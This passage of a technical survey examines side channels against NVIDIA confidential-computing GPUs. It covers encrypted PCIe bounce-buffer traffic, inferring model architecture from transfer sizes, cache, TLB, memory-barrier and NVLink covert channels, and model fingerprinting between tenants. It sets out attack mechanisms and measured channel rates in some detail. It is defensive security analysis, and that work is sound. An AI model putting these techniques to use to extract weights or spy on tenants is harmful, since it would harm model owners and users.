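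The rest is inference, which the paper labels as speculation. Gu and colleagues reason that weights and kernel code are too large for any route except the copy engines, so the software must encrypt them in shared memory for the engines to decrypt into the protected region. They expect kernel arguments and launch settings to go through a security engine such as the security processor. They also say the command queues need to be in the protected region or stay encrypted outside it. Their summary of all six paths has a question mark against CUDA for both confidentiality and integrity.

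*Confidential LLM Inference* states more definitely that all command buffers, kernels and data transfers over PCIe are encrypted and authenticated. This matches NVIDIA's own description, but the paper is a performance study and gives the claim as background, not as the result of a security test.

The weights are very likely encrypted, since the copy engines decrypt and check the data they bring into the protected region, and the software requests exactly the keys this would need. It is less certain whether the queue pointers and completion signals are encrypted. If CUDA relies on the security processor as unified memory does, some of its signals may also be in plaintext, and the host might then be able to see when some batches of work finish.

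The study did not recover any model's weights or architecture. The researchers think the remaining leaks could let an attacker infer something about the computation. They also write that encryption makes attacks like DeepSniffer and Hermes "more challenging", which does not mean it prevents them.

### What the length of a transfer reveals

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, which produces ciphertext of the same length as the plaintext, plus a fixed-size tag. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes common web protocols as scrambling content while barely changing its length and timing. The host can similarly observe the length and timing of a confidential GPU's transfers through the bounce buffer. A provider could hide the lengths by padding every transfer to a standard size, but this would use more bandwidth.

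The length of a transfer can narrow down the shape of a model's weight matrix, but several shapes could have the same length. Suppose the host sees a single transfer of 128 MiB (134,217,728 bytes) and guesses that each weight takes two bytes. The transfer would then hold 67,108,864 weights, which fits a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, 4,096 by 16,384, or 2,048 by 32,768. If each weight takes one byte, 8,192 by 16,384 also fits. Timing doesn't help to choose between them, because each would take around 13 milliseconds at about 10 gigabytes per second.

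The host may not see the 128 MiB matrix as one unit. If the software sends data in 4 MiB pieces, the matrix becomes 32 pieces of equal size, followed directly by those of the next matrix. A program that loads the model might also combine small matrices or split a large one across several GPUs. The sizes the host sees would then depend directly on how the software packs data, and only indirectly on how the model is built.

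The host sees the whole loading process, not just one transfer. Large models repeat nearly the same layer dozens of times, so a pattern of transfer lengths that repeats 60 times would suggest 60 layers. Pauses between transfers might show where one matrix ends. An attacker who knows the common designs could also rule out many possible matrix shapes, and could recognise a published model by comparing the loading pattern with a recording of that model being loaded. An unusual new architecture would be harder to work out.

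This attacker already knows roughly how large the weights are in total. When a provider ships an encrypted model to a customer's machine, the customer can see the size of the file and make a fair estimate of the number of weights.

None of this reveals the values of the weights. A matrix takes up the same number of bytes whatever numbers it contains, unless the software compresses it before encryption. After loading, the weights normally stay in GPU memory, and the link mainly carries prompts, commands and output. The host can then learn when requests arrive and probably how long the answers are, which is more of a risk to users than to the model's owner.

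One exception is the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a conversation without processing the earlier text again. Some servers move this cache to CPU memory and copy it back when the user returns. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured such copies on two Blackwell systems and found that confidential mode can more than double the time to restore a cache. They attribute the slowdown to the link, where encrypted copies are slow to set up and mostly run one after another.

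Copies that don't overlap are probably also easier for an observer to tell apart. The cache's size per token depends on the number of layers and the dimensions of the model's attention mechanism, so an operator who knew the length of a conversation could use the size of a copy to rule out some architectures. This is an inference from how the cache works, since Yin and Wang were studying speed.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes the closest recent attack. The attacker is a neighbour using a second GPU in the same machine, who measures contention caused by the victim's transfers between host and GPU. From this the attacker infers the length of a model's reply and whether the model refused. With a production serving system built on vLLM and LMCache, the signal was too weak to count as a leak.

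As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers weights or architecture details from a confidential GPU's encrypted PCIe traffic, perhaps partly because few people have tried. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (May 2026) lists attention patterns, access to the KV cache and speculative decoding (a technique for generating text faster) as sources of leakage that researchers have not yet studied systematically in confidential environments. A determined host could probably work out some of a model's architecture from transfer lengths, especially if the design is common.

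### Encrypting the link in hardware

Much of what the host can see comes from the bounce buffer, which is memory the host can read. NVIDIA's software therefore has to encrypt each kind of message separately, and Gu and colleagues found several items that it leaves in plaintext.

Two PCIe standards are meant to replace this arrangement. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a confidential VM establishes and ends trust in a device. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates the packets on the link in hardware. Once the VM has verified the GPU, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly. The CPU must also support this, through TDX Connect on Intel and SEV-TIO on AMD.

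The change would make the largest difference to an attacker who has only software on the host, because without a bounce buffer that attacker would no longer see the ciphertext of individual transfers. NVIDIA could also move the message headers, queue pointers and semaphores into private memory, which would close most of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. That would require driver changes, because link encryption doesn't protect anything the driver leaves in shared memory. The readable control registers are a separate problem.

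Encrypting the link in hardware would make less difference to someone with a protocol analyser. The encryption hides what the packets contain, but the analyser can still record when they pass and how much data flows in each direction. Individual transfers might be harder to separate than they are in the bounce buffer. On a customer's premises, the people who administer the host may also be free to open the machine. They could then still measure the traffic, but they would need the kind of equipment Zhu and colleagues used instead of software alone.

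Providers can't yet assume that they have this protection. Gu and colleagues report that, according to its release notes, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still limited both Hopper and Blackwell to the bounce buffer. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and more of the necessary code is planned for later releases.

CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, describes three flaws in the IDE specification itself. An attacker who can shape traffic at the PCIe interface may, under certain conditions, get a device to accept packets that are out of order or out of date. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the standard, has drafted a change to address reordering. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the reordering flaw a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10. The flaws mainly threaten data integrity,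 and neither description mentions a way to decrypt the weights.

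## Attacks by a neighbour sharing the same GPU

A tenant who rents part of a GPU runs programs on the same chip as the victim, so their programs compete for caches, internal links and memory. The tenant can't inspect traffic on the PCIe link as the host can, but researchers have used this competition to pass hidden messages between programs, infer the structure of neural networks and identify the language model a neighbour is running. None of the attacks covered here recovered a model's weights.

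Confidential mode blocks nearly all attacks by a neighbour on the same GPU, mostly because pass-through gives the whole chip to one virtual machine. NVIDIA has advertised confidential GPUs that several tenants share, which would bring back the shared hardware these attacks need. According to its deployment documents, NVIDIA doesn't support this on any GPU generation as of December 2026.

### How programs on one chip sense each other

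A data-centre GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own small cache, and they all share a larger one called the L2 cache. A cache holds copies of recently used data so that the SMs don't have to wait for slower memory. Its slots are grouped into sets, and data from a given memory address can go into only one set.

An attacker can fill a cache set with its own data and wait. If the victim then uses an address in the same set, the GPU removes some of the attacker's data to make room, and the attacker's next read takes longer. The attacker learns that the victim used an address in that set, but not what value was stored there, so even an attacker who could observe every cache access would mainly learn details of a model's architecture.

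Other parts of the chip leak in similar ways. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations from program addresses to physical memory addresses. Its space is also limited, so one program can push out another's entries. The on-chip network, which carries data between the SMs and the L2 cache, has limited bandwidth. Heavy traffic from one SM slows down another SM on the same link, but only until the traffic stops.

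An attacker who can read performance counters doesn't need to time anything, because the hardware has already counted the events. Programs that take turns on a GPU can also leak information, since an attacker can measure how long their own program waits between turns. In 2026 researchers used this method to estimate how long a victim's turns lasted, without needing counters or contention.

### From covert channels to neural networks

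*Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2017) was the first study of covert channels on GPUs used for general computing. It tested three NVIDIA cards, from the Fermi, Kepler and Maxwell generations. The researchers worked out how the hardware assigns work to streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which let them place a sender and a receiver on the same SMs. The sender pushed the receiver's data out of a small cache to signal a 1 and did nothing to signal a 0. The sender could also signal by competing with the receiver for arithmetic units, but only between groups of threads that used the same scheduler inside an SM.

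The researchers sent more than 4 megabits per second without errors between two programs by using many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and cache sets in parallel. They could also occupy enough of the GPU to keep other programs from running and adding noise. They controlled both the sending and receiving programs, and did not try to spy on another user's program.

Researchers have used performance counters to study uncooperative victims. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of the links between GPUs, describes how researchers monitored these counters to spy on graphics programs and general computation. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) and *Leaky DNN* (2020) targeted the architecture of neural networks.

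The fastest channel in this group is from *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs* by Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2021). On a V100, from NVIDIA's Volta generation, they ran a program that wrote heavily to memory on one SM, first alone and then alongside a copy on a second SM. The first program took twice as long if the two SMs were a pair on the same link, and no longer than before if they weren't. One pair could carry about 1 megabit per second, and many pairs together reached about 24.

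Clearing the caches between programs would not stop this channel, because it doesn't depend on their contents. Ahn and colleagues propose giving each SM fixed turns on the link, whether or not it has data to send. Like the 2017 work, their experiment recovered nothing from a program that wasn't cooperating with the attacker.

Attackers don't always need a precise clock. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier cache attack that uses an instruction for discarding cached data. (This is a different team from the Gu and colleagues who studied the H100's PCIe traffic.) The attacker changes a value in the cache, waits, then discards the cached copy. If the old value comes back, the change had not yet reached main memory, which suggests that nobody else's data had pushed it out of the cache. In 2024 researchers used this technique to identify the web pages a user visited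 and to recover what the user typed on a virtual keyboard. Confidential mode makes one common timing method unreliable, but that would not stop this kind of attack on a shared chip.

Some leaks come from outside the SMs and caches. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) limits how much of the processors and memory each program can use, but leaves the caches, memory bandwidth and special-purpose engines shared. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied these shared resources in *Veiled Pathways*. On a desktop RTX 3080, the memory clock rose from 405 to 9,251 megahertz whenever a program ran, even an empty one, and another program could read the clock speed without administrator rights. The signal is slow, since the researchers spaced their test launches half a second to four seconds apart.

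The researchers also monitored how busy the GPU's video and JPEG engines were. The time the video encoder spent at full load grew in proportion to a video's length, frame rate, width and height, so a neighbour could learn something about the video. For a language model, the memory clock probably reveals little more than when the GPU is active.

### Leaks between partitions

NVIDIA introduced Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) with the A100 in 2020. MIG splits the hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own SMs, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory. Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed by experiment that a neighbour in another partition can't evict the victim's data from the L2 cache.

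In 2023 researchers found that MIG did not fully separate partitions on Ampere GPUs such as the A100, because all the partitions shared the last-level TLB. They used it to build a covert channel and to fingerprint image-recognition models, although Gu, Levine and colleagues point out that the fingerprinting worked only while the victim was loading the model. According to NVIDIA, Hopper fixes the leak.

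*Behind Bars* found a different leak on Hopper itself, using an H100 and then an H200. It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. The NVIDIA driver appears to issue barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and their effect reaches the L2 cache of every partition. The researchers first noticed this with NVIDIA's profiler, which reads performance counters. They then found a type of memory read that becomes about 0.7% slower while a neighbour launches kernels. The slowdown is steady enough to measure, so the finished attack doesn't need the counters.

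As a covert channel it peaked at 1.57 kilobits per second, thousands of times slower than the on-chip network of the V100. It was more useful for spying. Language models launch kernels in different rhythms, and the team recorded 300 traces of each of 20 published models to train a classifier. The classifier then identified the model in new traces with an F1 score of 94.28%, where guessing at random would be right about 5% of the time. (F1 combines how many of the identifications are correct with how many of the true cases the classifier finds.)

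The traces also showed when a model finished processing its prompt and started generating its answer. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, the attack found the exact number of output tokens (words or parts of words) 97.4% of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. The prompt was much harder to measure on Llama-3.2 1B, which processes its input very quickly.

Both results depend on fairly quiet conditions. The researchers assumed that the victim served one request at a time, but a busy commercial server handles many together. On such a server, an attacker could still see some output lengths but could not match them to particular requests. Other tenants who launch kernels also add noise, and two busy ones roughly halved the covert channel's capacity.

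The attack might reveal some architecture details of an unknown model, because kernels run in the same order as the model's layers. The published version probably samples too slowly for this. GPT-Neo made about 19,000 kernel launches in one run, and the attacker took 15,000 samples over three seconds, so a typical sample would cover more than one launch. The team did not try to reconstruct any model's layers.

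*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more leaks between MIG partitions, on the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to NVIDIA's Grace CPU and lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters track which parts of that memory the GPU uses often. After 256 accesses to a 64-kilobyte page, the hardware normally notifies the driver, which moves the page into GPU memory. All the partitions share these counters, and there are only enough for a few hundred pages. One tenant can take over a counter that another was using, and the second tenant can tell because its page doesn't move when it should.

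The other leak comes from the GPU driver. Tenants on the GH200 run in containers, which isolate their software but share one operating system and driver. When one tenant keeps the driver busy, another tenant's memory pages take longer to move.

Each leak gave a covert channel of slightly more than 8 kilobits per second. By timing the driver, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could also distinguish between language models with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average. A spy could learn about a tenant who ran nothing on the GPU, because some of that tenant's CPU work also delayed the driver. For language models, the attack is again fingerprinting, and it recovered no weights.

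NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue. It said the leak is coarse-grained and that tenants who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. The first reason is fair if the concern is theft of weights. As the researchers replied, the attack works without a shared NVLink connection, so the second reason doesn't really address it.

### Whether tenants can share a confidential GPU

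Every attack so far requires the attacker's code to run on the victim's GPU, though it may run in a different partition. NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent about whether this can happen in confidential mode.

On its product page for MIG, NVIDIA describes Hopper and Blackwell as "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". A table on the same page lists seven "secure tenants" for each of four Blackwell systems. Gu, Levine and colleagues report that NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing presents confidential MIG as an official configuration, with cache side channels mitigated. They could not test it because NVIDIA had not released the driver.

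Users have run into the same problem. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that they could not enable MIG on a GPU once confidential mode was on. The reply is that the combination "is not currently supported", despite being advertised. Another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, notes that the newer white paper omits the shared-GPU case included in the first. A respondent suggests that the hardware might support it but hasn't tested this.

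The deployment documents are more consistent. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container architecture list the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 in the first general release and add the B300 in version 1.1.0, all five with pass-through only. Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each container inside its own virtual machine. Its *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* also lists single-GPU and multi-GPU pass-through as the supported modes.

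NVIDIA also sells virtual GPUs (vGPUs), which let several virtual machines share one chip, often by taking turns. They have their own side channels. In 2026, researchers used the TLB to spy on one virtual machine from another, identifying web pages and revealing hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page for the early-access version of the container architecture states that vGPUs are not supported, and later releases don't add support for them.

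These documents are better evidence than the product page because they list the combinations that NVIDIA has validated. Current GPU generations therefore probably do not support confidential partitions or confidential vGPUs shared between tenants, even if the chips contain some of the necessary hardware.

NVIDIA advertises both MIG and confidential computing for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but doesn't say on either page whether customers can use them together. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for the container architecture doesn't list Rubin. A provider planning to use Rubin should ask NVIDIA directly.

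MPS may arrive sooner, since NVIDIA wrote in August 2025 that it "might be enabled in a future release". This would be a smaller change, because with pass-through all programs sharing the GPU would belong to the same confidential VM. A provider running several customers' code in one VM would have to worry about attacks between those customers, but another tenant's VM would still have no access to the GPU.

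Confidential MIG would mostly expose smaller models, because a model that needs several whole GPUs leaves no partition for a neighbour. In the *Behind Bars* experiments, the attacker's partition had about 10 gigabytes of memory. The two models that the paper discusses most closely each had little more than a billion parameters.

### What pass-through removes

The table compares what each attack needs with what a tenant outside the confidential VM would have under NVIDIA's supported configurations.

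| Signal | What the attacker needs | Outside tenant under pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and arithmetic units, as in Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Code on the same GPU | Not available |
| On-chip network, as in Ahn and colleagues | An SM on the same internal link | Not available |
| Performance counters | A shared GPU and readable counters | Neither is available |
| Memory clock and media engines, as in Miao and colleagues | A shared GPU and its status readings | No shared GPU |
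| Memory barriers, as in Gu, Levine and colleagues | Another MIG partition | Not available |
| Page-migration counters and driver delays, as in Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Another MIG partition and the same driver | Neither is available |
| PCIe contention | A shared route between CPU and GPUs | Possible on some machines |

The same condition also limits a malicious program inside the confidential VM. It could create contention in a cache or on the on-chip network, but nobody outside the VM would have a program on the chip to receive the message. It therefore couldn't use the channels of 4 and 24 megabits per second to get the weights out.

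If sharing were allowed, disabling performance counters would not stop the memory-barrier attack in *Behind Bars*, which needs only a clock. The counters in *PAGE404* help the GPU decide where to keep data and are different from the ones a profiler reads, so disabling performance counters wouldn't necessarily affect them. If NVIDIA released confidential MIG, the *Behind Bars* attack would be an obvious one to test first.

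The GH200 is further from supported use because its Grace CPU is an Arm design. In 2023 NVIDIA listed Arm CPUs with Arm's own confidential computing feature as suitable partners for the H100, but in the 2025 revision Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel and AMD CPUs, as does the container architecture's support table. *PAGE404* therefore describes a machine on which NVIDIA does not currently offer this kind of protection. On the supported machines, each confidential VM runs its own copy of the GPU driver, which would also remove the driver-delay signal.

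### PCIe contention between separate GPUs

Pass-through separates the GPUs, but data may still reach them by a shared route. Several GPUs in a server may connect to the CPU through the same PCIe switch, so a transfer to one can slow a transfer to another. Encryption does not prevent an attacker from measuring these delays, because the attacker times its own traffic and does not need to read the victim's.

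Miao and colleagues showed that MIG partitions share PCIe bandwidth and used this to build a covert channel between them. They also cite earlier covert channels between virtual machines with GPUs, and between a GPU and a network card. These channels work best when the victim moves a lot of data. Gu, Levine and colleagues explain that the side-channel attacks assumed either that the victim was training a model or that the model was too large for GPU memory, so the server had to keep swapping parts of it in and out. A model that fits in GPU memory creates little PCIe traffic while it answers requests, and other devices on the bus add noise.

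A neighbour could probably learn the most while the server loads the weights. If it saw the PCIe link stay busy for 18 seconds and knew that confidential transfers run at about 10 gigabytes per second, it could estimate that the model occupied roughly 180 gigabytes. This would reveal the model's total size, but none of its weights and very little about its architecture. The signal may also be weaker than on an ordinary GPU, because encryption slows the transfers to a fraction of what a modern PCIe link can carry.

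Whether a confidential VM shares a GPU with a neighbour depends on the deployment. Hopper machines can host several confidential VMs. For the container architecture, however, the *Supported Platforms* page requires all the GPUs on a host to be assigned to a single VM, while the *Release Notes* apply this rule only to multi-GPU pass-through. On a customer's own premises, the host could also assign itself the neighbouring GPU, but it would gain little because it can already watch the bounce buffer. In a public cloud, a provider worried about other tenants can remove this channel by reserving the whole machine.

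## Attacks through NVLink between GPUs

Pass-through keeps a neighbour's programs off the victim's GPU, but the GPUs in a large server also connect to each other. A language model split across several GPUs sends results between them over NVLink many times for every word it generates. Three studies published between 2023 and 2025 showed that an attacker running a program on one GPU can use these connections to learn what a program on another GPU is doing. The researchers identified running programs and, in one case, the size of a small neural network's hidden layer, but none of them recovered any weights.

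All three studies used P100 or V100 GPUs, which NVIDIA sold before it offered confidential computing. On current confidential GPUs, a VM that uses NVLink normally has the server's whole NVLink network to itself, so the attacker in these studies would have no GPU on that network to use. That might not hold for rack-scale systems, in which 72 GPUs share a set of switches and the operator can divide the GPUs among several tenants.

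### How traffic from one program delays another

An NVLink connects a GPU to another GPU or to a switch. NVIDIA's DGX-1 server had eight P100s and no NVLink switches, so each GPU had direct links to only some of the others. The links gave each GPU 160 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, about five times that of PCIe at the time. After enabling access through NVIDIA's software, a program on one GPU could read and write the memory of any GPU directly linked to it.

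Later servers added NVSwitch, a chip that joins many links. NVIDIA says it lets every GPU communicate with every other at full NVLink speed. On the H100 server that Gu and colleagues used, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches.

Programs can slow each other down at several points in such a network. Two transfers over the same link share its bandwidth, so one may wait for the other. Two programs that use memory on the same GPU compete for its L2 cache, even if one runs on a different GPU. If the GPUs are connected through a switch, data from two GPUs may also queue for the link from the switch to a third. A spy can detect slowdowns at any of these points by timing its own transfers.

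### Contention in a remote GPU's cache

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari et al., 2023) describes an attack on one GPU in a DGX-1 from another. When a program on GPU B reads memory that belongs to GPU A, the data is cached in A's L2 cache, not B's. An attacker on B can therefore allocate memory on A and use it to fill parts of A's cache without running any program on A.

The attacker then reads the same data repeatedly. In tests, a read took about 630 clock cycles if the data was still in A's cache and about 950 if another program had pushed it out. The attacker needed no administrator rights, but had to find out by experiment which of its memory addresses shared a cache set. These groupings usually stayed valid from one run to the next. V100s showed a similar timing pattern.

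The researchers first built a covert channel in which a sender on GPU A signalled bits through the cache, as in the 2017 channel between programs on a single GPU. With four cache sets in use at once, 1.3% of the bits arrived wrong. Using more sets made the channel faster but less accurate.

The paper gives the speed as 3.95 megabytes per second throughout, even in a table that lists earlier channels in kilobits and megabits, but its timings suggest that the unit should be megabits. Each cache set carries one bit per reading, and a reading takes at least 630 cycles. A P100 runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second, so four sets could carry at most about 9.5 megabits (1.2 megabytes) per second, which is enough for 3.95 megabits but not for 3.95 megabytes.

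In the side-channel experiments, the victim was an ordinary program. The attacker monitored 256 cache sets and recorded which ones the victim disturbed over time, producing an image of the victim's memory use. The researchers trained an image classifier on such images from six NVIDIA sample programs, such as matrix multiplication and a histogram. It identified the right program in 99.91% of 7,200 test samples. This fingerprinting task had only six possible answers, and the programs behave quite differently from one another.

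The researchers also spied on a small neural network while it was learning to recognise handwritten digits. Its single hidden layer had 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The average number of cache misses rose with the size of the layer, from 5,653 for the smallest to 10,197 for the largest, so the attacker could tell which of the four sizes was used. The recordings also showed that training had made two passes over the data. The layer's size is an architecture detail, but the attacker only had to choose between four known options, and a modern language model has far more details to infer.

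Dutta and colleagues ran all of this with no other programs disturbing the cache. They suggest that an attacker could reduce noise by occupying enough of a GPU to keep other programs off it, but acknowledge that this is harder when the victim isn't cooperating.

For this attack to work on a confidential GPU, the attacker would have to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. The protected region alone might not prevent that. Gu and colleagues note that a small part of the GPU's memory stays outside the protected region, where other GPUs can reach it. That part probably uses the same L2 cache as the rest, so an attacker who could reserve memory there might still disturb the victim's data. The main obstacle is pass-through, which prevents other tenants from reserving memory on the GPU.

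### Congestion on the link itself

Dutta and colleagues suggested that NVLink might also leak through contention on the link. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested this on two V100s in *Beyond the Bridge* (2024). The attacker and the victim run on separate GPUs, and the attacker needs direct memory access between the two GPUs but no special privileges.

In their covert channel, the sender copies 1.25 megabytes from one GPU to the other to signal a 1 and stays idle to signal a 0. The receiver repeatedly copies 256 bytes in the opposite direction and times each copy. A copy took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and about 68,000 when the sender was using it, so the receiver can distinguish the two cases with a single threshold.

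Zhang and colleagues measured the channel at 45.5 kilobits per second with 3.22% of the bits wrong, over five runs of 10,000 bits. The abstract of the conference version, *Beyond the Bridge* (2025), gives 33 kilobits per second for what appears to be the same channel, without explaining the difference. The researchers may have repeated the measurement, or slowed the channel down to reduce errors. The difference has little effect on what an attacker could do, since each bit takes about 22 microseconds at the higher speed and about 30 at the lower.

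In the side-channel attack, a spy program repeatedly sent data over NVLink and timed each round while a victim ran one of four molecular simulations. The four recordings look different when plotted. The 2024 paper leaves automatic classification to future work, so it gives no accuracy figure. It also reports no tests with other programs running, and none of its victims was a neural network.

This channel is much slower than the cache channel but simpler to set up, because the attacker doesn't have to map the cache first. Clearing or partitioning the cache would not stop it.

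### NVBleed and the Google Cloud test

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by using both the timing of transfers and the counters that record how much data crosses each link. Its timing-based covert channel reached 70.59 kilobits per second on V100s, with 4.78% of the bits wrong, and 60.71 kilobits per second on P100s, with 1.86% wrong.

The side-channel results are stronger than those in *Beyond the Bridge*. The researchers fingerprinted 18 applications, including scientific programs and deep-learning workloads, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. They tried this with the link counters and with timing alone, so blocking the counters would not fully remove the leak. They could also usually tell which of several characters Blender, a 3D graphics program, was rendering.

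The researchers repeated the Blender attack on Google Cloud between two virtual machines they had created inside a single rented instance, and got F1 scores above 88%. The result shows that running two programs in separate virtual machines doesn't necessarily stop the leak when their GPUs share NVLink connections. It doesn't show that Google places different customers on linked GPUs. The researchers also controlled everything that ran in the instance, which probably made it quieter than a busy shared machine.

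The spy in the Google test read the counters on its own GPU. Confidential mode disables performance counters, but it is set separately for each GPU, so a neighbour whose GPU is in ordinary mode could presumably still read its counters. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes the disabled counters as the ones that NVIDIA's profiling tools use. It doesn't mention counts of NVLink traffic, so a provider would have to ask NVIDIA whether confidential mode disables those counts too.

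Timing would be even harder to block, because a spy on a neighbouring GPU would use its own clock. Asad and Grunseid describe confidential mode's limits on GPU timers as a defense against timing side channels, but those limits affect only programs on the confidential GPU.

*NVBleed* comes closest of the three to an attack on a real AI workload, but it identifies only applications that the attacker has already recorded. The researchers left recovering a model's layers and testing machines that use NVSwitch to future work. There is also little independent confirmation, since Dutta, Marquez, Barker and Abu-Ghazaleh took part in all three studies.

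### What NVIDIA encrypts in each generation

NVIDIA's treatment of NVLink in confidential mode has changed several times since 2023. In the early-access software for Hopper, confidential GPUs did not use NVLink. According to a reply in the forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, an operator could assign several GPUs to one confidential VM, but they would work independently. Each GPU could run its own copy of a small model, but a model that had to be split across GPUs could not use NVLink.

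NVIDIA then introduced Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s that encrypts traffic on PCIe but not on NVLink. It assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one confidential VM. According to NVIDIA, leaving NVLink unencrypted improves performance, and attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Checking the switches matters because they handle NVLink traffic in plaintext, so one with altered firmware might be able to copy it.

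Protected PCIe therefore relies on keeping everyone else off the NVLink network. That should stop another tenant from launching any of the three published attacks, because the spy in each study ran on a GPU connected to the victim's, and with Protected PCIe every connected GPU belongs to the victim. A malicious program inside the VM could still create congestion, but no outsider would have a GPU on the network to measure it.

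Protected PCIe mode offers much less protection against someone who can tap the NVLink wires. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent confirms that a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. They add that NVLink analysers are probably hard to obtain, and that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board and might cause errors that the user would notice.

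The data such an attacker would read depends on how the software uses the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, the most common arrangement, each GPU keeps a slice of each layer's weights and exchanges intermediate results with the others. The weights would cross NVLink only if the software loaded them onto one GPU and copied them to the others. The intermediate results are still sensitive because they depend on the user's prompt and the weights. In principle, someone who recorded enough of these results might be able to calculate some of the weights, but none of the studies here attempted this.

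Protected PCIe needs newer GPU firmware than Gu and colleagues had on their server, so they had to rely on NVIDIA's material to describe the mode. They say an attacker at the switches, or on the links to them, could read or alter the traffic between GPUs.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the software support came later than the chips. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a forum user reports that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs and is told that support will come in a later release. Another message in the thread confirms that eight B200s work with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

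| Configuration | GPUs in one confidential VM | NVLink traffic | Possible neighbours on the NVLink network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One | None between GPUs | Not relevant |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Eight | Plaintext | None |
| Blackwell, HGX B200 or B300 | Up to eight | Encrypted | None if the VM has all eight |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rack scale, up to 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Depends on how the operator divides the rack |

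The words "up to" suggest that a confidential VM on Blackwell could have only some of the eight GPUs. If it had four, the operator might give the other four to someone else or use them to spy on the VM. NVIDIA's container architecture rules this out for VMs with several GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe no such rule for Blackwell in general.

### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

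NVLink encryption stops an observer from reading the results that GPUs exchange, but the exchange still uses bandwidth, since an encrypted message takes up at least as much of the link as the original. Encryption could even make contention slightly worse. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18%, so the same program fills a larger share of the link.

Encryption also raised the median time for small writes between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. A fixed delay would not hide contention, because the attacker looks for changes in the time. An irregular delay would add noise, but the study, which was not about security, reports only the median, so it doesn't show how much the delay varies.

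A system could hide the volume of its traffic by sending dummy data when it has nothing else to send. Asad and Grunseid's results give no sign that Blackwell does this. Encryption overhead rose and fell with the amount of real traffic, and confidential mode didn't increase energy use. Their results also show how much the traffic depends on the workload. With one model that used tensor parallelism, the slowdown from confidential mode grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, which didn't split its attention layers this way, the slowdown fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

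The volume of traffic could reveal some of a model's architecture. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine their results at every layer, so each output token produces a regular series of bursts. An observer who counted 80 bursts per token might conclude that the model has 80 layers, or 40 if the software sends two bursts per layer.

The size of a burst depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. If a model had a width of 8,192 and stored each number in two bytes, the GPUs would have to combine about 16 kilobytes at each layer for one token. This would rise to 512 kilobytes if the server handled 32 requests at once, but a model half as wide would produce the same amount with 64 requests. The observer could not tell the two models apart without knowing how many requests the server was handling.

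An observer who can also send prompts would have an easier time. The operator of a machine on a customer's premises may also be its main user, and could send a single long prompt when the server is otherwise idle. In the same example, a prompt of 4,096 tokens would produce about 64 megabytes at each layer if the software processed it all at once. That is about 50 times what Zhang and colleagues moved to signal a 1 in *Beyond the Bridge*, while the 16 kilobytes for a single output token is about 75 times smaller. Processing a long prompt would therefore probably be much easier to see than writing an answer. Since the observer would know the prompt's length, they could estimate the model's width from the size of the bursts.

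These estimates assume that the observer can measure the traffic accurately. The amount on each link also depends on how the software combines the results, and many servers split long prompts into smaller pieces. Still, the number of layers and the width are among the most basic architecture details, and encryption isn't designed to hide either.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. If these are on different GPUs, the amount of data sent between two GPUs depends partly on the user's text. Someone who could measure the traffic on each link separately might learn something about the prompt or about how the model chooses its sub-networks.

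The values of the weights don't affect how much data the GPUs exchange, except through the choice of sub-networks. That choice depends on a small set of weights, but traffic volume would give only a vague indication of their values.

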